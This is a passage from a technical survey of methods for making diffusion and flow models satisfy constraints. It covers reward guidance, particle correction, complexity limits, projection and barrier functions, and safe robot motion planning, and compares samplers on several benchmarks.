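An obvious remedy is to draw a few possible finished outputs from the noisy state and average over them, instead of evaluating one average output. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) works out the effect in an exactly solvable case, where the data are bell-shaped and the *reward* (a score to be raised) falls with the square of the distance from a target. When the reward's strength times the data's variance equals 1, ideal steering moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and leaves a third of the variance. Guidance from a single draw per step moves the mean 108% of the way, past the target, and leaves only 14% of the variance. More draws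 help very slowly, because the most that k draws can change the result grows like √(log k).

Their own remedy is to weaken the reward while many outcomes remain open. They replace the reward strength λ with λ/(1 + 2λσ²), where σ² is the variance among the finished outputs still possible. This makes guidance exact for data spread equally in every direction, and it adds negligible computation once someone has chosen a value for the data's spread. On FLUX.1, a large text-to-image model, the weakened guidance avoided distorted images at least as well as averaging over eight draws, with an eighth of the computation per step.

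No such adjustment helps when the reward's gradient is zero. Dandapanthula and Boffi take two equally common, well-separated clusters and give everything below zero the same penalty. The gradient of this reward is zero almost everywhere, so the starting noise determines the cluster, and guidance based on draws leaves half the samples in the wrong one however large the penalty is. Running the sampler n times from fresh noise and keeping the best output finds the right cluster with probability 1 − 2^(−n), or 94% for n = 4.

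### When to push and how hard

Early in sampling, every noisy state has nearly the same chance of passing, so h is almost flat and its gradient carries hardly any information. Jaiswal and Farooque measured this on handwritten digits, with the constraint that the digit be a 3. The variance of their estimated h fell by a factor of 492 between noise levels 100 and 900 (out of 1,000). In tests on small photographs, classifiers at level 750 were within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. A large gradient step at that stage moves the sample in an almost arbitrary direction while the sampler is setting the picture's broad layout.

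Some methods therefore apply guidance only over a middle range of noise levels. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, adjust the strength continuously. They point out that a constant strength gives the noisiest steps far more weight, because the standard noise rate varies roughly a hundredfold over a run. Their schedule divides the strength by that rate and also reduces it near the end, where small network errors have large effects. At high strengths on three versions of Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model, the schedule reduced the garish colours that constant guidance produces and kept more variety for a given image quality.

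Most people expect a strength above 1 to sharpen the distribution in a simple way. On the usual account, classifier-free guidance at strength γ samples in proportion to

p(x | c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ)

This multiplies an image's conditional probability by the ratio p(x | c)/p(x), raised to the power γ − 1, so images that are especially typical of the prompt gain the most. The account is wrong in general, as Du and colleagues first observed in 2023. At each noise level the sampler does follow the score of this product, but multiplying two noised distributions is not the same as multiplying the clean ones and then adding noise. For samplers that add no fresh randomness, Jiang and Ma derive the missing factor:

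exp( −½ γ(γ−1) ∫ g(s)² · ‖ ∇ log p_s(x_s | c) − ∇ log p_s(x_s) ‖² ds )

The integral is taken along the path x_s that leads to the finished image, and g(s)² is the noise rate. When γ exceeds 1, an image loses probability if its path passed through states where the conditional and unconditional scores differed greatly. The sampler can therefore produce two images at different frequencies even if the simple product has the same value for both.

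The effect of guidance on the samples depends on the data. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) studies mixtures of bell-shaped clusters, where guidance makes outputs easier to classify and less varied. According to *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), Chidambaram and colleagues found that with two clusters on a line, strong guidance crowds samples against the far edge of the chosen cluster, and a small error in the network can then push them outside the data. *Angle Domain Guidance* adds that with many clusters in many dimensions, this crowding affects only the outer clusters.

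In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead treat the unconditional model as one broad blur and the conditional model as several distinct clusters, because unconditional samples are much worse in practice. In their solution, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the overall mean by γ, which exaggerates its features, and also draws samples towards the image the sampler would make from zero noise. They tested the second effect on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose images split about evenly between two types, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance strength rose, the type shown by the zero-noise image became more common, but some images of the other type remained even at high strength. The theories disagree about where samples gather, but none predicts that guidance preserves the original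 proportions.

The strength matters even for a hard constraint, because the sampler works with h_t at intermediate steps, where the probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power leaves it unchanged, but raising these intermediate probabilities to a power above 1 favours noisy states that are almost certain to pass over those that will only probably pass. For the robot arm, that should mean too many wide detours and too few of the tighter motions that are also safe.

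### Samples that exploit the guide

Guidance raises the reward through whatever change is easiest. When Dandapanthula and Boffi rewarded FLUX.1 for blue pixels, ordinary guidance produced a flat blue picture without the artist or the candles in the prompt. When they rewarded brightness inside a circle, it removed a welder who was standing in the way. Both formulas measured color or brightness correctly, but maximizing them was the wrong goal. A learned reward also has errors of its own. When they used ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences, and prompted for a split scene of a miner above and below ground, they got a single dramatic picture with no split.

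A classifier used as the guide has the same weakness. Its gradient points towards anything that raises its output, including patterns that no person would recognise as the intended class. If evaluators use the same classifier to count successes, they will count those patterns too, so they need a separate judge. Jaiswal and Farooque used the defining rule where they had one, as with pixel statistics, and a separately trained classifier where they did not. At their highest guidance strength, all the samples passed a rule that an image contain enough red, while the separate classifier accepted 87.5% of the attempted ships and 71.5% of the attempted cats. A separate classifier is still an imperfect test, because two classifiers trained on the same photographs can make the same mistakes, so it is safer to have people label a sample of outputs.

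### Learning h from yes-or-no labels

Jaiswal and Farooque asked whether a sampler can be steered using only the results of a yes-or-no check, which has no gradient. They run the check once on each clean training example, add noise to the example, and train a small network to predict the result from the noisy version. Training minimises squared error, so the prediction approaches the average result for each noisy state. Because each result is 0 or 1, that average is the probability of passing, h. The base model stays frozen, and the check never runs during sampling. They acknowledge that a classifier trained on noisy states learns the same function, and they contribute controlled measurements of how best to use it.

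Their main tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs, and an existing diffusion model that takes 1,000 steps per image. They ran guidance at strength 2 and, for comparison, generated unguided images until 1,000 had met each of two constraints. The FID in the table measures distance from real photographs that meet the same constraint.

| Constraint | Pass rate of base model | FID, rejection sampling | Share passing, guided | FID, guided | Reduction in sampling time per acceptable image |
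|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% of pixels red | 30.8% | 48.4 | 97.2% | 48.8 | 3.0 times |
| Top half clearly brighter than bottom | 22.5% | 42.4 | 99.5% | 39.2 | 4.2 times |
| More than 61% of pixels red | 1.7% | not reported | 95.5% to 99.0% | 79.8 to 80.2 | 53 to 55 times |

A guided step takes only about 6% longer than an unguided one, so the saving comes almost entirely from avoiding rejected images. The saving grows as the pass rate falls, because guidance still needs little more than one attempt. The pass rate in the last row is estimated from 2,000 images, so within its margin of error the saving could be anywhere from 38-fold to 77-fold.

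In the first two rows, guidance gives this saving with no visible loss of quality. Its FID is lower than rejection sampling's in the second row, but rejection sampling reproduces the base model's restricted distribution by construction, so guidance can't be more exact. FID compares images with real photographs, which Jaiswal and Farooque also used to train their network, so guidance may correct some of the base model's errors. The third row has the largest saving, but nobody has measured what guidance does to the distribution there. The row has no FID for rejection sampling, and only 585 real photographs met the constraint, so the guided FID of 80 isn't comparable with the scores above it.

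Training the network also took about 440 seconds on one graphics card. Based on sampling times on the same card, the time saved in sampling makes up for this after roughly 20 acceptable images at a pass rate of 1.7%, but only after about 500 at 30.8%. These figures exclude labelling time, which is negligible for a pixel rule but could take up most of the total if each label required a physical simulation or a person.

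Increasing the guidance strength soon stops helping. For the 5% red constraint, going from strength 2 to 5 raised the share of images that passed from 97.2% to 100%, but it also raised the FID from 48.8 to 58.2. At strength 15, all the images still passed, but the FID was 93.1. At strength 2, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the images in the table failed, so an application that allows no violations still has to check its guided outputs.

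The most useful finding for people who build these systems is that pushing every sample equally hard lowers the share that pass. Since ∇ log h equals ∇h/h, the exact push tends to be largest for samples that are likely to fail. Many guidance methods lose this difference because they rescale every gradient to a fixed length. To isolate the effect, Jaiswal and Farooque kept the direction of each push, the schedule over time and the average size, and changed only how the size varied between samples. Giving every sample an equal push cut the share passing by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points, across two constraints and three separately trained classifiers, while FID changed by at most 1.2. Making the push proportional to 1/h recovered between a third and two thirds of the loss. The equal push also did worse in all 26 further configurations they tried, by 1.1 to 22.4 points.

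A second problem with fixed-length gradients is that they push hardest at the noisy start of sampling, where h carries the least information. At strength 5 on the red constraint, this rule also made every image pass, but its FID was 187.0, compared with 58.2. Many of its images were a red field with a small object in it.

The method also worked on molecules in a test using QM9, a database of small molecules. The target was a low molecular weight and few sites for hydrogen bonds, a scaled-down version of a common filter for drug candidates. Guidance at strength 10 raised the share of molecules that passed from 54.3% to 96.8%, but the share that were distinct fell from 98.0% to 83.2%, and to 63.2% at strength 50. A competing method, which generates five candidates at every step and keeps the best, had a pass rate of 96.0%, with 97.8% of the molecules distinct. It took 7.4 times as long as the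 model's standard sampler, which may be acceptable to a chemist who wants variety. Adding the gradients of two separately trained networks raised the share of molecules that both passed the filter and contained a ring from 39.6% to 78.3%.

Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were weaker. Images had to be nearly grey, and 7.2% of unguided images were. Guidance raised this to 60.0%, but only at a strength of 75. The five-candidate method reached only 9.0%, with 16 times the computation. Judging by the reported times, guidance still needs about a sixth of the computation of redrawing per acceptable image, but two in five outputs fail. Fixed-length gradients did slightly better at their best setting, reaching 65.1% at strength 10, but fell to 24.7% at strength 75. The paper therefore does not extend its finding about step sizes to models of this kind.

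### Correcting guidance with particles

If the estimate of h is wrong, a single guided run has no way to recover the right proportions. Particle methods run K samples side by side and use them to correct one another. After each step the sampler gives every particle a weight, then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. In the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, which *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced, the weight for a step from x_(t+1) to x_t is

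w = [ p(x_t | x_(t+1)) / q(x_t | x_(t+1)) ] · [ ĥ_t(x_t) / ĥ_(t+1)(x_(t+1)) ]

Here p is the base model's probability of making that step, q is the guided sampler's, and ĥ is the estimated chance of passing. The first ratio corrects for the bias from guidance. A particle that reached x_t only because guidance drove it there has a large q and a small p, so it loses weight. The second ratio gives more weight to particles whose estimated chance of passing has risen. If one particle's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while another's falls from 0.3 to 0.15, this ratio is four times as large for the first.

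When the weights from a whole run are multiplied together, the intermediate estimates cancel, since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. As *Reverse Diffusion Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) explains, the estimate at the last step is the exact value for the finished sample, so earlier errors don't change the final target. With enough particles, the result approaches the restricted distribution even if ĥ is poor, but the method is then wasteful because most particles end up with negligible weight. One could also skip the intermediate weights and correct only at the end, but *Conditioning diffusion models by explicit forward-backward bridging* (2024) notes that this is inefficient, as few unguided samples will resemble the ones wanted.

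*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) generalizes the same idea as Feynman-Kac steering. The user chooses a factor for each step, called a potential, so that the factors along a path multiply to the desired weight of the finished sample. When the moves come from the unmodified base model, the method needs no gradient and works with a check that only accepts or rejects. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow models, where the sampler needs fresh noise at each step because copies of a particle would otherwise all follow the same path to the same output.

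Running K particles takes K times as many model calls as a single run. With 16 particles and a ten-step sampler, that is 160 calls, against an average of 590 for rejection sampling at a pass rate of 1.7%. Most of the 16 results may descend from one or two early particles, though, so they are not independent. If every particle fails the final check, the system has no output, as when rejection sampling reaches its cap. Extra candidates can still be worth the added computation. In Jaiswal and Farooque's test with handwritten 3s, gradient guidance reached 95.1%, while drawing five candidates at every step and keeping the best reached 100% but took 5.7 times as long.

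### Why no method is fast for every constraint

Gupta and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, no estimator can always make exact conditional sampling about as fast as ordinary sampling. A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on such functions. Suppose a generator outputs a random string s together with f(s), where f is a one-way function. Producing these pairs is easy, since the generator can pick s and then compute f(s). But sampling a pair whose second part equals a given value requires finding an s that f maps to that value, which means reversing f.

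The full proof encodes f(s) in the fine detail of the numbers, which added noise erases. A network of reasonable size can then denoise these samples accurately, so the difficulty comes from the conditioning rather than the base model. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of measurements the output must match. Rejection sampling's running time grows at nearly that rate, and particle methods would need exponentially many particles.

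Even a simple-looking reward can be hard to impose. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows that a reward that rises steadily in one direction is easy to impose exactly. The sampler shifts the network's input by a known amount and adds a constant to the score. But the problem can become intractable when outputs are rewarded for keeping one weighted sum close to zero. If each coordinate is +1 or −1 and the weights are whole numbers, the best outputs divide the weights into two groups with equal totals, a classic problem for which no fast general method is known. The proof uses enormous coefficients, and the paper leaves open whether moderate ones are equally hard.

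These results concern worst cases, built so that a noisy state gives no usable hint of whether the finished sample will pass. They don't imply that avoiding a wine glass is hard. A half-denoised picture, for example, does show whether it is turning red. Jaiswal and Farooque's saving of more than 50 times is consistent with the theory, because their sampler is approximate and their constraint becomes visible well before the image is finished. A builder with a new constraint can check beforehand by measuring how well a classifier predicts, at each noise level, whether the finished sample will pass. If the classifier does no better than guessing until the last few steps, gradient guidance has little information to use.

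*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) compares two ways of staying close to the base model while increasing the reward. One reweights the outputs, changing how often each appears, and the other moves each output a short distance towards a higher reward. Rewards that are intractable under the first approach can be tractable under the second. In the paper's example, the base model has two equal clusters centred at −2 and +2, and the reward peaks at +2. Reweighting cuts the left cluster's share from 50% to about 11% and keeps both clusters near where they were. Moving the outputs shifts the left cluster's centre to 0, where the base model's density is only about 3% of its peak, so the more tractable approach produces implausible outputs, as projection does.

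## Enforcing hard limits at every sampling step

Guidance makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. When the final sample must lie in a specified safe set, a sampler can use projection or a control barrier function to correct each intermediate state, instead of only reducing a penalty.

### Projecting after each step

Per-step projection lets the model take an ordinary denoising step, then moves the result to the nearest point in the safe set C. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, write it as

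x_(t−1) = Π_C( x_t + (β_t/2) · ∇ log p(x_t) + √β_t · z )

The expression in brackets is the ordinary step, with step size β_t and fresh noise z, and Π_C is the projection. Suppose one of a robot's *waypoints*, the positions its path should pass through, lands 4 cm inside a safety zone around the glass. The projection moves it out by 4 cm, and the next denoising step starts from the corrected path.

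The last projection is enough to put the final sample in C, provided the solver finds a point in C, so projecting only once at the end would give the same guarantee. Projecting earlier can improve quality because the network can adapt the rest of the motion to the corrected part. But a noisy state inside the zone might have finished outside it anyway, so some of these corrections are unnecessary. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from a bell-shaped distribution with a disk cut out of it, the projected runs mostly gathered along the edge of the disk.

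### The barrier condition

A *control barrier function* b(x) measures how far a state is from breaking the constraint. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Instead of demanding safety at once, the barrier condition limits how quickly b may fall:

b(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) · b(current state), with κ between 0 and 1

For the glass, let b be the distance in centimetres from a waypoint to the edge of a round safety zone, and let κ be 0.5. The waypoint is 4 cm outside the zone, and the denoiser proposes moving it 3 cm towards the glass and 4 cm sideways. The condition allows the waypoint to close at most half the gap, or 2 cm, so the smallest sufficient correction moves it 1 cm back from the glass and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. The next step can close at most half the remaining gap, so the waypoint can approach the edge but not cross it.

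The sampler finds the smallest correction by solving a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. If d is the proposed step and v the corrected one, the program is

minimise ‖v − d‖² subject to ∇b(x) · v + κ · b(x) ≥ 0

The product ∇b · v approximates the change in b. With one obstacle, the solution is a short formula:

v = d + [ max(0, −∇b · d − κb) / ‖∇b‖² ] · ∇b

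In the example, ∇b has length 1, ∇b · d is −3 and κb is 2, so the correction is 1 cm. Each additional obstacle adds an inequality.

Sampling starts from noise, so many waypoints begin inside the zone, where b is negative, and the same condition forces them outwards. A waypoint 4 cm inside may be at most 2 cm inside after one step, then 1 cm, and so on. Halving never reaches zero, so *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims for a line slightly outside the true edge. If that line is 1 cm outside, the waypoint starts 5 cm short of it. Three halvings leave it 0.625 cm short, which is 0.375 cm clear of the zone.

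Xiao and colleagues prove that every waypoint is safe by the end of sampling. The proof assumes that b is differentiable, that the steps are small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and that the quadratic program has a solution at every step. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to several robots, states the last assumption explicitly. The program may have no solution where two safety zones overlap, because a waypoint may have to move left to leave one and right to leave the other.

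The main SafeDiffuser experiment added two obstacles to a maze that a diffusion planner had learned without them. The planner generates a path of 384 waypoints in 256 denoising steps. In 100 runs, the worst unconstrained path went almost through the centre of an obstacle, while every waypoint from SafeDiffuser stayed outside both. The average task score fell from 1.60 to between 1.52 and 1.56, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Ordinary gradient guidance scored only 0.38 and still violated the constraints. Solving SafeDiffuser's optimization problem numerically raised the time per denoising step from 6 to about 106 milliseconds, but a closed formula that handles the two most pressing obstacles reduced it to 7 milliseconds.

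### Why a corrected path can get stuck

The correction has a serious fault that these results don't show. If the arm's path runs straight through the glass, it enters the safety zone at the front and leaves at the back. The correction pushes each waypoint in the zone away from the centre, so those in the first half move back to the front edge and the others move on to the back edge. Every waypoint is now safe, but two neighbouring ones are on opposite sides of the glass, and an arm moving from one to the next would hit it.

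Xiao and colleagues call this a *local trap*, which they define as a waypoint stuck on the boundary and far from the previous one. Every path from the basic version of their method had at least two local traps. Their guarantee covers only the waypoints, and they leave movement between waypoints to a lower-level controller. The task score doesn't reveal the problem because it counts only time spent near the goal.

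The correction causes traps because ∇b describes the obstacle's shape and contains no information about the motions the model has learned. Exact guidance would push towards a learned route, but a barrier correction pushes towards the nearest exit. At the next step the noisy path still resembles the direct route, so the network pulls the waypoint back towards the glass and the correction cancels the pull. This can continue until sampling ends, leaving the waypoint at the edge. To change routes, the path has to move far enough to resemble the start of a left-hand or right-hand motion while enough noise remains for the network to complete it.

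### Tightening the safe set gradually

The other two versions of SafeDiffuser relax the constraint for most of the run, so that waypoints can cross the obstacle while the path takes shape. One penalizes violations but allows them until the last ten steps. The other starts with a tiny obstacle and enlarges it, mostly over the same period. The share of paths with at least one trapped waypoint fell from 100% to 46% with the first version and 47% with the second, and the share with at least two fell to 17% and 21%. Correcting only during the last ten steps did about as well, leaving 39% of paths with at least one trapped waypoint and 8% with at least two. It took 11 milliseconds per step on average, even with the numerical solver.

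*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) also begins with a loose constraint but tightens it from the first step. It replaces b(x) with b(x) + s(t), where the slack s(t) starts large enough that the initial noise counts as safe and shrinks to zero by the end. The states that satisfy the loosened constraint form a narrowing "safety tube". At each step the sampler draws its random noise first and then computes the smallest correction that keeps the state in the tube, so the noise cannot undo the correction.

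The proof is a short induction. The loosened barrier starts at zero or above, and each step preserves at least a fixed fraction of it. When the slack reaches zero, the sample is in C, whatever its shape. However, the theorem assumes that every step meets the exact barrier condition, while the program enforces a linear approximation. Gadginmath and colleagues don't bound how much error this approximation can accumulate, although none of their final samples in pixel or action space violated the constraint.

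Gradual tightening aims to make most of the correction early, when the network can still rebuild the rest of the sample around it. They support this with a bound on the KL divergence between the guided and unguided outputs:

KL ≤ ½ · E[ Σ ‖u_k‖² · Δt / g_k² ]

Here u_k is the correction at step k, Δt is the step length and g_k is the noise level. By this measure, the same correction counts a hundred times more when the noise level is ten times lower.

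The bound is wrong for the method as described, because its proof treats the correction as if the sampler had chosen it before seeing the noise. In a one-step sampler on a number line where only positive numbers are safe, every sample that starts outside the safe set and would end too low is moved to exactly the same point. A noticeable share of the outputs has this one value, which the base model produces with probability zero, so the true divergence is infinite while the bound is finite. Weighting by noise is still a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't prove that the method stays close to the base model.

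The experiments give limited support for early tightening too. One test required bedroom images to contain a given picture of a window and compared several schedules for the slack. Image quality outside the window was nearly the same for all of them, with FIDs between 47.09 and 47.22 against unguided images, and variety was about 10% lower than without the constraint. Gadginmath and colleagues also report that the linear approximation was most accurate with an exponential schedule and least accurate with a cubic one. They attribute this to the cubic schedule tightening late, but by their own formulas it tightens early, with 12.5% of the slack remaining halfway through sampling, compared with 18% under the exponential schedule and 50% under a linear one.

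In another test, which used one random seed, they switched the corrections off partway through. Omitting them from the last 5% of the run made no visible difference, but omitting them from the last 30% lost the fine lines in the window, and omitting them from the last 60% lost most of the window's content. The early corrections set the rough layout, but the later ones were still needed to meet the constraint.

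The robot experiment is more persuasive. A simulated arm pushed a T-shaped block to a target, and the constraint limited how sharply its commanded path could bend. Over 100 episodes, the unconstrained policy broke the limit 14 times per episode on average, and the corrected policy never did. Both had an average reward of 0.92, but the correction increased the time to generate an action chunk from 47 to 63 milliseconds. The limit applies directly to the commands the policy generates. Avoiding a collision is harder because the system must also predict where those commands will take the arm.

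### From a safe plan to a safe motion

Zhang and colleagues measured this difference between plan and motion. Their planner generates a sequence of future states, and a second network, the *inverse dynamics model*, infers the action that should lead from the current state to the next one. The robot takes that action and plans again.

Besides projection, they tested two cheaper methods that put a price on violations. In the *primal-dual* method, a multiplier λ sets the strength of the push towards safety, and it changes after each step according to the violation g, which is positive when the sample breaks the constraint:

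λ ← max(0, λ + η · g)

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on the constraint, keeps rising while violations persist. The *augmented Lagrangian* method adds a penalty on the square of the violation. For the primal-dual method, Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal distribution as the number of steps goes to infinity, assuming an accurate score and smooth gradients. The constraint in this theorem holds on average, so motions 5 cm inside the safety zone could offset others 15 cm outside it. Counting only positive violations prevents this offsetting, but they say they cannot guarantee that every sample satisfies the constraint.

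They applied these methods to two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a swimmer, with a limit on the speed of one joint. The table shows total violation, so lower is better.

| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed | Time per denoising step (hopper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 | 2.6 ms |
| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.65 | 931 ms |
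| Per-step projection | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.61 | 931 ms |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 2.7 ms |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 3.1 ms |

SafeDiffuser and projection produced plans with no violations, yet the hopper and the swimmer both broke the limit when executing them. On the swimmer, the two methods that use less compute produced slightly unsafe plans but were much safer in execution. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to plans that stay closer to the expert demonstrations, where the inverse dynamics model is more accurate. The swimmer's reward fits that explanation, at 86 to 89 for these two methods and about 60 for SafeDiffuser and projection. When Zhang and colleagues raised the error of the hopper's inverse dynamics model from 2% to 25%, violations during execution more than doubled for projection and for both methods that use less compute.

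The strict methods are also too slow to be practical. At 931 milliseconds per step and at least 200 steps, one plan would take more than three minutes, and the robot executes only the plan's first action. Much of that time is due to the numerical solver, as the closed formula of Xiao and colleagues shows.

### Keeping a safe way out

Kim and colleagues' method builds the dynamics into the sampler. It is a form of *model-predictive control*, in which a controller uses a model of the machine to choose the best actions over a short period ahead. The method computes each denoising direction without a trained network, by simulating many possible command sequences and scoring them with a cost function.

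At each of 100 denoising steps, the sampler draws 20,000 command sequences around its current estimate and runs each through a *shield*. The shield checks the commands in order and, like the vehicle filter of Park, Sung and Ahn, accepts one only if it finds a safe continuation. It simulates only one continuation, a fixed backup manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. When a command fails, the shield replaces it and the rest of the sequence with the backup manoeuvre. The sampler then averages the shielded sequences, giving more weight to those that score better, and uses the result for the next step. Because an average of safe motions can be unsafe, the sampler runs the final sequence through the shield again.

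Kim and colleagues prove that the vehicle then remains safe indefinitely, even after the plan ends. This is stronger than a guarantee that the waypoints are safe, but it requires an exact model of the vehicle, a known backup manoeuvre and a safe starting state. It also assumes that nothing goes wrong between consecutive time steps.

In simulated parking among 36 obstacles, with 100 trials for each of three vehicle models, the method had no violations. It succeeded in every trial for a car and a simple tractor-trailer, and in 98% of trials for a tractor-trailer with limited acceleration. Planning took 0.3, 0.6 and 1.6 seconds respectively on one graphics card. With the simple tractor-trailer, the same planner had violations in 36% of trials when it used a penalty for collisions, and in 43% when it used gradient guidance. Projection took 33 minutes on average for the car, even with only six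 obstacles, and exceeded the one-hour limit in every tractor-trailer trial.

The first two vehicle models can stop instantly, which makes the backup trivial, but no real truck can stop that way. The method also has no base model to stay close to, so a motion is good if its cost is low. To apply the method to the drawer, someone would have to write a cost function for the whole task, which learning from demonstrations was supposed to avoid.

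Diffusion can also work with model-predictive control. A trained network proposes a motion, and a conventional optimiser adjusts it at each denoising step to satisfy the dynamics and the constraints. The optimiser may fail to find a safe solution if the network's proposal is poor.

### When the safe set is wrong

These proofs apply only to the set that the engineers wrote down. If the camera places the glass 3 cm from its true position, the sampler will keep the arm away from the wrong spot. Engineers who know the maximum error can add a margin. Ravish and colleagues do this for robots that must predict one another's positions, with a margin that grows in proportion to the prediction error. However, larger margins leave less free space, and in a narrow passage they may leave none.

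When an obstacle moves, its next position is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested this case with a simulated ball that had to avoid a second, moving ball and could observe only that ball's current state. Projection reduced the violation rate only from 37.7% to 25.8%, while the primal-dual method reduced it to 2.2%.

For images, even writing b is difficult. Gadginmath and colleagues tried using image classifiers as the barrier for unwanted content, but the classifiers sometimes gave unsafe images a high safety score. The barrier condition then already held, so the sampler made no correction.

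They also tried the window constraint on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which denoises a compressed version of the image and then decodes it. The window came out blurred and in the wrong colours. They attribute this to the decoder having no exact inverse. But they evaluated the constraint on the decoded image, so any final state that met the constraint would have decoded to the correct window. More likely, the linear approximation broke down or no compressed state could satisfy all the pixel constraints at once.

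## Choosing between them for a robot's actions

A robot carries out part of each chunk of actions, then samples the next chunk from the state it has reached. A correction that makes one chunk safe can therefore make later chunks worse, and scoring outputs individually won't show this. The most useful evidence comes from tests that apply several controls to the same policy over whole tasks. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons to evaluate their own sampler, CS-Pi.

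### Draw, project, add noise, resume

CS-Pi works on a flow policy, which goes from noise at time 0 to a finished chunk of actions at time 1. It needs a program that finds the nearest safe chunk, but it does not need a gradient at any noisy state.

1. Run the policy from pure noise to get a chunk a.
2. Find the nearest safe chunk, a_c, and measure the distance δ = ‖a − a_c‖. If δ is within a tiny tolerance, execute a and stop.
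3. Otherwise compute a restart time n = k/(k + δ) and mix fresh noise ε into the safe chunk: a_n = n · a_c + (1 − n) · ε.
4. Run the unmodified policy from time n to time 1, and take the new chunk back to step 2.

If no chunk passes within a set number of rounds (five on the shelf task and the real arm), the sampler executes the projection of the last chunk.

Suppose the first chunk takes the arm through the wine glass. Plain projection would execute the implausible motion that just clears the glass. CS-Pi uses that motion only as a restarting point. It adds more noise when δ is larger because a chunk that grazes the glass needs a small change, while one that goes through the middle may need a different route.

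The setting k controls how far the policy can move away from the projected chunk. If step 4 sampled exactly from the chunks that the noisy state could become, the next chunk would have the density

q(a) ∝ p(a) · exp( −‖a − c‖² / 2σ² ), with σ = δ/k

where p is the base model's density and c is the safe chunk shifted by σε. This is the policy seen through a window of width δ/k. Take δ = 0.5. With k = 0.01, the restart time is 0.02 and the window is 50 units wide, so the next chunk is almost a fresh draw, as in rejection sampling. With k = 50, the restart time is 0.99 and the window is 0.01 wide, so the next chunk stays close to the projection. The formula is only approximate in practice, because an Euler sampler always turns a given noisy state into the same chunk. Bhattacharya and colleagues also have no proof that the loop converges.

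In the earlier test with two clusters, CS-Pi moved 85.9% of the blocked draws to the open cluster, compared with 92.5% for rejection sampling, using practically the same number of model calls. It therefore saves no calls when half of all draws pass. It should have an advantage when safe chunks are rare.

### How the samplers compared

The first table covers two simulated tasks. In the 2D task, a point crosses a square to a goal, past obstacles absent from the demonstrations (six layouts, 200 runs each). In the shelf task, a seven-jointed arm moves a 4 cm cube from a shelf to a table, past new obstacles (five layouts, 150 runs in all). Safe success means finishing without a collision. Log-likelihoods are means per dimension, and model calls are totals for a run. The table also includes two methods not yet described. Trust Sampling is a form of guidance that takes several gradient steps at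 each noise level and stops when the clean-sample estimate becomes unreliable. SafeFlowMatcher is a barrier method for flow policies.

| Method | 2D: safe success | 2D: log-likelihood | 2D: model calls | Shelf: safe success | Shelf: log-likelihood | Shelf: model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 5.2% | 1.66 | 456 | 3.3% | 15.02 | 240 |
| Gradient guidance | 67.2% | 1.49 | 298 | 32.0% | 10.42 | 240 |
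| Trust Sampling | 34.9% | 1.43 | 4,421 | 53.3% | 12.23 | 1,104 |
| Rejection sampling | 79.4% | 1.66 | 73,921 | 34.7% | 14.22 | 8,745 |
| Projection | 99.8% | −85.89 | 52 | 55.3% | 11.41 | 240 |
| SafeDiffuser | 100.0% | 1.44 | 92 | 13.3% | 7.50 (median) | 240 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 45.2% | −463 | 220 | 44.7% | 10.90 | 432 |
| CS-Pi | 99.0% | 1.53 | 283 | 81.3% | 17.96 | 271 |

On the shelf task, most of the controls avoided the obstacles but often failed to pick up the cube. Gradient guidance collided least often, in 0.7% of runs, but reached the goal in only 32.0%. Projection collided in 6.0% and reached the goal in 58.7%, compared with 75.3% for the uncontrolled policy. CS-Pi collided in 3.3% and reached the goal in 84.7%. Rejection sampling stayed close to the policy but still collided in 38.7% of runs, presumably because it reached its cap of 100 draws in many situations. It also needed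 36 times as many model calls as the base policy.

Some of these figures overstate CS-Pi's advantage. Four repeat evaluations on the shelf at the same setting gave between 70.7% and 78.7%, with a mean of 75.8%, so 81.3% was higher than usual. CS-Pi was also the only method that could fall back on a final projection, and without it the score was 74.0%. Even at these lower scores, CS-Pi is about 20 points ahead of projection. The likelihood result is weaker, because CS-Pi's mean is well above the base policy's but its median is slightly below (9.68 against 10.00, with projection at 8.45). A small number of very likely chunks must therefore be raising CS-Pi's mean. Its chunks are about as plausible as the policy's own, and the means exaggerate the differences.

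The number of model calls also leaves out most of the computation time. On the shelf, CS-Pi made only 13% more calls than projection, but a run took 76 seconds of computation, compared with 49 for projection, because the search for the nearest safe chunk is slow. Gradient guidance took 22 seconds and the base policy took under 5.

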